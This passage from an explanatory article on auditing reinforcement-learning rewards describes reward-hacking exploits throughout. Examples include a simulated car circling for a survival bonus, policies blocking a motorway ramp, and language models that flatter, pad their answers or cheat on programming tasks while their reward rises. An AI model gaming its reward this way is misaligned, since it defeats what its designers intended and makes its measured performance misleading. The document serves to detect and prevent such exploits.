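Logging each reward term separately can expose an exploit that the total return hides. Under version B of the invented reward, the intended drive earns 100 for distance and 40 for survival, while circling earns 10 for distance and 200 for survival. A designer who saw only the totals, 140 and 210, might think the policy had learned to drive better.

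CARD records the total for each reward term throughout training, along with the success rate and episode length. After training, it compares the episodes with the highest and lowest returns step by step. A designer can do the same by hand, and also examine the episodes where the return and the performance metric disagree most.

Comparing return with the performance metric only once can miss exploitation. In Beigi and colleagues' experiments without the Auditor, the two diverged at different times. For flattery, both rose for a long period before performance fell. For excessive length, performance peaked early and then declined while the reward kept rising. For programming, the reward rose sharply once the model learned to cheat, and performance fell below its starting level. The designer should therefore plot both throughout a run that lasts at least as long as the final policy's training.

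A few clean training runs are also weak evidence that a reward can't be exploited. If an exploit appears in one in five runs on average, there is a 33% chance that it appears in none of five runs. It takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At the 95% confidence level, five clean runs are compatible with an exploit that appears in up to 45% of runs.

Changing the training set-up may uncover more exploits than repeating the same kind of run. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, policies with small networks merged onto the motorway, while those with larger networks blocked the ramp. Training more small networks might therefore have missed the problem. With a limited budget, it makes sense to vary the network size, the algorithm and the length of training as well as the random seed. If a policy then does badly, the designer still has to compare returns to find out why.

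### Keeping a change log

In 2022, Gilbert and colleagues proposed Reward Reports, documents that record what a learning system optimises and the assumptions behind that choice. Developers are supposed to update them as the system changes, so a reader can see how the reward has changed.

Knox and colleagues found gaps in most of the published descriptions of driving reward functions they reviewed. They suspect that such gaps tend to accompany faults in the reward, though they did not test this. They also think that writing down the full specification, with the reasons for each choice, may help designers notice problems themselves.

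An audit log should include rejected versions of the reward. Without a record of version B, a later designer might raise the survival bonus back to 0.2 to make the car more careful. The number of versions also matters, because a good result from the fiftieth version may owe more to luck than the same result from the third.

A note that the car "circled" is open to interpretation, so the log should also link each entry to the recordings that led to it. Auditors can then score those episodes again under every later reward.

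### An audit sequence

A team could combine these methods as follows, starting with the cheapest.

1. Write down the performance metric, the reward and the training set-up. Look for missing outcomes, outcomes counted twice, and terms that reward a way of acting instead of a result.
2. Collect recordings of the intended behaviour, doing nothing, failing halfway and every known exploit. Add some scripted bad behaviour, such as the hopping that earned a high reward in the BIRD study. Agree on which recordings should outscore which.
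3. Score all the recordings under the new reward, term by term, with and without discounting. Revise the reward if a pair is in the wrong order, or record why the team accepts it.
4. Calculate how many successes offset one serious failure, and decide whether that is acceptable.
5. Ask somebody who did not write the reward to beat the intended return by any means. If the simulator is fast enough, have a program search for revealing environments too.
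6. Train several policies and plot every reward term and the metric throughout. Watch the episodes with the highest returns and those where return and metric disagree.
7. Repeat the training with other seeds, algorithms and network sizes, and for at least as long as the final run.
8. Save each new exploit, enter it in the log and return to step 3. Do the same after any later change to the reward or the set-up.

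Step 5 would probably have caught the fault in version D, since waiting just short of the destination is an obvious thing to try when every step earns a bonus. But no team can try every sequence of actions. A car that chooses among only three actions ten times a second has more than $10^{71}$ possible sequences in a 15-second simulation. Training and search examine a tiny fraction of these, and are biased towards behaviour that is easy to reach from where they start.

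The audit also depends on the team's judgement of what is good. If the metric wrongly penalises a car for being hit from behind, or the recordings don't show how hard a robot presses on a patient's arm, a harmful policy can pass every step.

Repeating the audit weakens it further. A team that keeps revising a reward until it ranks all the saved recordings correctly has fitted the reward to those recordings, much as designers overfit a reward to one learning algorithm. The team can reduce this overfitting by setting aside some exploits and environments at the start and using them only once, to test the version it intends to keep. If that version fails, the next test needs new exploits and environments.
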